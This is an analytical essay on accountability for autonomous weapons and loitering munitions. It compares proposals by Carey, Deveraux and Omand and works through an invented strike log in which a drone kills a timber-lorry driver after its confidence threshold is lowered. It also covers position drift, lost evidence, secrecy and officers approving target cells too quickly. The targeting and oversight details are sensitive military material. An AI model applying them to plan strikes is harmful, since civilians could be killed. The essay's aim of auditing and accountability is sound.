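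In Carey's record, every boundary would have "an author, a rating, a timestamp, and an expiry." After a wrongful strike, an investigator could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly, whether the system's rating was honestly earned, and whether military need justified the designation. All three questions concern decisions made before launch. If a properly rated drone hit a lorry in a properly classified cell, the record would show that everyone had followed the rules, but not what the drone mistook the lorry for.

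### Deveraux's four requirements

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, focuses on the people who plan the mission. Deveraux criticizes US policy for regulating the development of autonomous weapons in detail but giving commanders little guidance on when they may launch one. The framework's four parts are certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

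Deveraux would require a formal qualification for operators and planners, whereas Carey would certify machines. Authority would vary with the weapon, so a joint task force or a division might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion might control less controversial ones. Most restrictions would come from a planning checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas, target types and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Accountability would require reports, investigators with technical expertise and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation.

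Deveraux applies the framework to three missions: hunting critical targets, protecting forces and denying terrain to an enemy. In one version of the terrain mission, loitering munitions would watch a supply route that enemy forces must use. Certified operators would work in the headquarters during planning, and a published order would authorise the mission. The restrictions might let the munitions attack if they find three or more vehicles together or identify a bulk fuel carrier, but only at times that suit friendly operations. The headquarters would keep track of every activated munition, and the strikes would be checked afterwards through surveillance.

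The order would be valuable evidence because it would show who decided that three vehicles make a convoy. It might also show that the decision was a bad one, since three lorries full of refugees would meet the same condition. Elsewhere, Deveraux suggests that policy could bar attacks on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones, which would rule out many supply convoys. For another version of the mission, Deveraux proposes attacking only armoured or tracked vehicles, a restriction that would protect the refugees much better than the three-vehicle rule.

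Accountability is the hardest part to carry out here. Deveraux concedes that munitions on such a mission could strike without anyone knowing. An investigator would then have complete paperwork up to the launch but almost nothing from the minutes after it.

### Omand's logged weights

David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wants software to record part of the moral reasoning as well. A commission he chaired concluded in 2014 that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions, but he has since changed his mind. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, he proposes that commanders assign weights to considerations such as military effect, civilian harm and confidence in the intelligence, and that software balance them. The weights would be "explicit, logged and auditable", and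 the commander who set them would be accountable for a wrong decision.

Omand gives no formula, but an invented one shows what an investigator could learn from the log. Suppose destroying a launcher is worth 10 points, and the commander subtracts 5 points for each civilian death the software predicts. The drone attacks if the total is above zero. It detects a launcher beside a farmhouse and the software predicts 0.2 deaths, so the total is 10 − 1 = 9 and the drone attacks. The strike kills four people inside the house. If the software had predicted four deaths, the total would have been 10 − 20 = −10, and the drone would not have attacked.

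The log would show that the commander's weight was strict enough to protect the family and that the estimate of 0.2 was wrong. If the commander had set the weight at 1, the total would have been 6 even with a correct estimate, and the log would be evidence against the commander. So Omand's log can distinguish a bad value judgement from a bad estimate. But he is too quick to hold the commander accountable for both, because engineers may have built the software that failed to count people indoors.

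Chris Cole of the campaign group Drone Wars UK rejects the whole idea. In a Guardian interview relayed by RTVI's *«Нашелся крайний»*, he argues that AI only processes data and can't judge whether someone is a civilian or whether deaths are proportionate to the military gain. This is a serious objection to letting the software decide, but a much weaker one to logging, because investigators would want the weights and the estimate even more if the software had judged badly.

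### The timber lorry, item by item

The three proposals cover the decisions before launch fairly well but what happens inside the weapon rather poorly, and a usable record needs both. Suppose the drone has a data link this time, and its operator can abort an attack but doesn't have to approve one. At 14:52 the drone hits the timber lorry and kills the driver. The entries in the table are invented.

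| Item | Entry | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Author, time and expiry of the area | A planner drew it at 09:10; the commander approved it at 11:30 for use from 14:00 to 15:00 | Who included the road, and that the window was still open |
| Evidence behind the area | A traffic count three weeks old | The staff didn't know that timber lorries had begun using the road |
| Target classes | "Rocket launcher" only | Nobody had approved lorries, so the software misidentified this one |
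| Software version | Version 7; testers had tried only version 6 | The test results didn't cover the software that flew |
| Confidence threshold | A programming officer lowered it from 0.90 to 0.80 at 12:40, at the planner's request | Who accepted more doubt, and when |
| Sensor data | The drone's last pictures and its estimated position | What the software had to work with, and whether a person could have recognised a lorry |
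| Match score | 0.83 | The lorry passed at 0.80 and would have failed at 0.90 |
| Human override | None; the link had failed at 14:47 | The operator could not have stopped the attack |

Together, the threshold and the score show that the driver would probably have lived if nobody had lowered the threshold at 12:40. The commander had approved the area more than an hour earlier, so the investigator should find out whether anyone told the commander about the change.

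Engineers can repeat the match if they have the software version and the pictures. If version 7 again scores the lorry at 0.83 and version 6 scores it at 0.41, the update is part of the cause, and so is the decision to use it without new tests. Engineers could also run version 7 on pictures of 50 other loaded timber lorries. If it accepted 20 of them, the fault would be systematic, and the force should ground every drone that carries the update.

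Different log entries would lead the investigator to different people. If the lorry had scored 0.97, the lower threshold would have made no difference, and the investigator should concentrate on the software and whoever accepted it. If the link had worked and the operator had watched a clear picture of a lorry for 30 seconds, the operator would have a great deal to explain. Without a log, the operator might seem to be at fault simply for having been on duty.

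A court might need to know what the programming officer expected to happen. The record can't establish that, so the investigator would also need messages and interviews. The planner's written reason for the request would help, because "launchers are about to fire" is a better reason than "earlier drones found nothing".

For decision-support software such as Maven, the log should show whether the software proposed a target, ranked it or only displayed it, how old the intelligence was, and how long each reviewer had the file open. In al-Rawi's case, the entry on the software's role would have answered Airwars' question.

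A force that logs only its strikes can't calculate the software's false-match rate, because that also requires records of the look-alikes the software rejected. The force would have to keep those records and check afterwards what its weapons had hit.

### Stale maps and drifting drones

A map of permissions can be out of date as soon as someone approves it. Carey admits that keeping the designations right as a battle moves "is the real work", but says military staffs already produce the intelligence this requires. Minab is a reason to doubt that they always use it. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building there several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The database's replacement is years behind schedule. The imagery was reportedly seven years old.

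Carey's expiry times wouldn't have solved this problem. A commander could have approved the Minab site as military on the morning of the strike, with a correct name, time and expiry, based on that old imagery. The table therefore includes the evidence behind the area as well as the approval. A rule could also bar any designation whose evidence is older than a set limit, which might have to be a day for farmland during a harvest.

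When jamming cuts off satellite navigation, a drone has to estimate its position from its own motion, and the error grows with time. Carey replies that engineers can measure this drift, and that nobody should certify a drone for a cell if its position is more uncertain than the cell's size allows. That rule is sound, but it limits how finely planners can divide the map. If the error could reach 500 metres, a drone would have to stay 500 metres inside every boundary. In the 100-square-kilometre square of farmland, that leaves 81 square kilometres if the whole square is one cell, and none if the cells are one kilometre wide.

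Drift also affects the investigation, because the drone's log records the drone's own estimate of its position. The log could show the drone inside the box when the lorry was outside it, so the investigator should compare the log with the location of the wreckage.

### When the weapon destroys the evidence

A loitering munition normally destroys itself in the attack, along with any pictures and scores it hasn't sent. A data link can save them by sending them before impact, and the aircraft that carry Rafael's SPICE-250 bombs record video from each weapon until it hits. Jamming may block the link in the places where armed forces most want autonomy. The time, position, class and score would take far less bandwidth to send than video, so a force might save those even if it lost the pictures.

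Much of the record survives the strike because the area, target classes, software version and threshold all exist before launch, and headquarters can keep them. Only the sensor data, the score and the record of the last minutes of flight could be lost. If surveillance later photographs the wreck, engineers can run the same software on pictures of similar lorries to find out whether the mistake was likely, though they won't recover the original score. Deveraux also wants munitions that find no target to report in, return to base or fly to an area where they can destroy themselves. Returning to base is by far the most useful option for an investigator, because the munition still carries records of the objects it detected and rejected.

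Enemy forces may also find surviving computers, as Ukrainian investigators did after the attack in Zaporizhzhia. A force can encrypt the data, but it then has to recover the wreckage or keep a copy elsewhere to use the data itself.

Rerunning the software is a reliable test only if it hasn't changed since launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes many AI weapons as black boxes and warns that machine-learning systems can adapt in real time. If a weapon adapted in flight, the copy at headquarters would no longer match the software that chose the target. This is another reason to forbid weapons that change their own profiles during a mission. Deveraux doubts that commanders will always be able to get an explanation of what such software does, and expects policy to rely more on audits afterward. Reruns suit that approach because engineers can measure how often the software errs without understanding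 why.

### Who may see the record?

These records don't help outsiders if they are secret. According to Shabibi, the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. The Los Angeles Times reports that Admiral Cooper promised Congress in May to be transparent about Minab, but it isn't clear how much of the report the public will see. Deveraux's "external" reviewers would come from outside the unit, but apparently still from within the military.

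Armed forces have good reasons to hide some entries, since an enemy who knew the threshold and the target profile could build better decoys. But disclosing that AI helped find a target gives away very little, and Central Command's technology chief volunteered this about the strikes of February 2024. A government could publish whether software nominated or identified the target, the date of the intelligence and the rank of the person who approved the strike. Judges or inspectors with security clearance could examine the rest. The inspectors would have to be independent of the command that ordered the strike, and the system would have to prevent that command from altering entries afterwards.

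### Approving a hundred squares an hour

Officers could approve cells as mechanically as operators approve individual targets. At five minutes per cell, an officer would need more than eight hours to review the farmland's 100 cells, but each permission lasts one hour. A kill box of the size used in 1991 would have about 3,100 such cells and take about 258 hours to review.

Carey answers that commanders can choose cells large enough for people to review deliberately, which isn't possible with individual targets in a fast battle. AI could draft the map, and people would make the final decision. But larger cells are more likely to put a farmhouse and an empty field under the same rule, which is the problem the map was meant to solve. If AI drafts the map, the officer is again reviewing a machine's recommendations, though with more time.

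More time before launch is an advantage when planners get it. Before the war with Iran, staff prepared targets in days rather than the weeks or months it took in earlier conflicts, according to Bloomberg findings quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. The targets were fixed sites, which are easier to study in advance than traffic on a road.

Timestamps would at least expose the worst cases. If the log showed that one officer had approved 100 cells in four minutes, that officer could not plausibly have considered each one. An officer who works more slowly could still be inattentive, so a force should also test its approvers in exercises. It could mark a cell that contains a clinic as empty and count how many officers notice.
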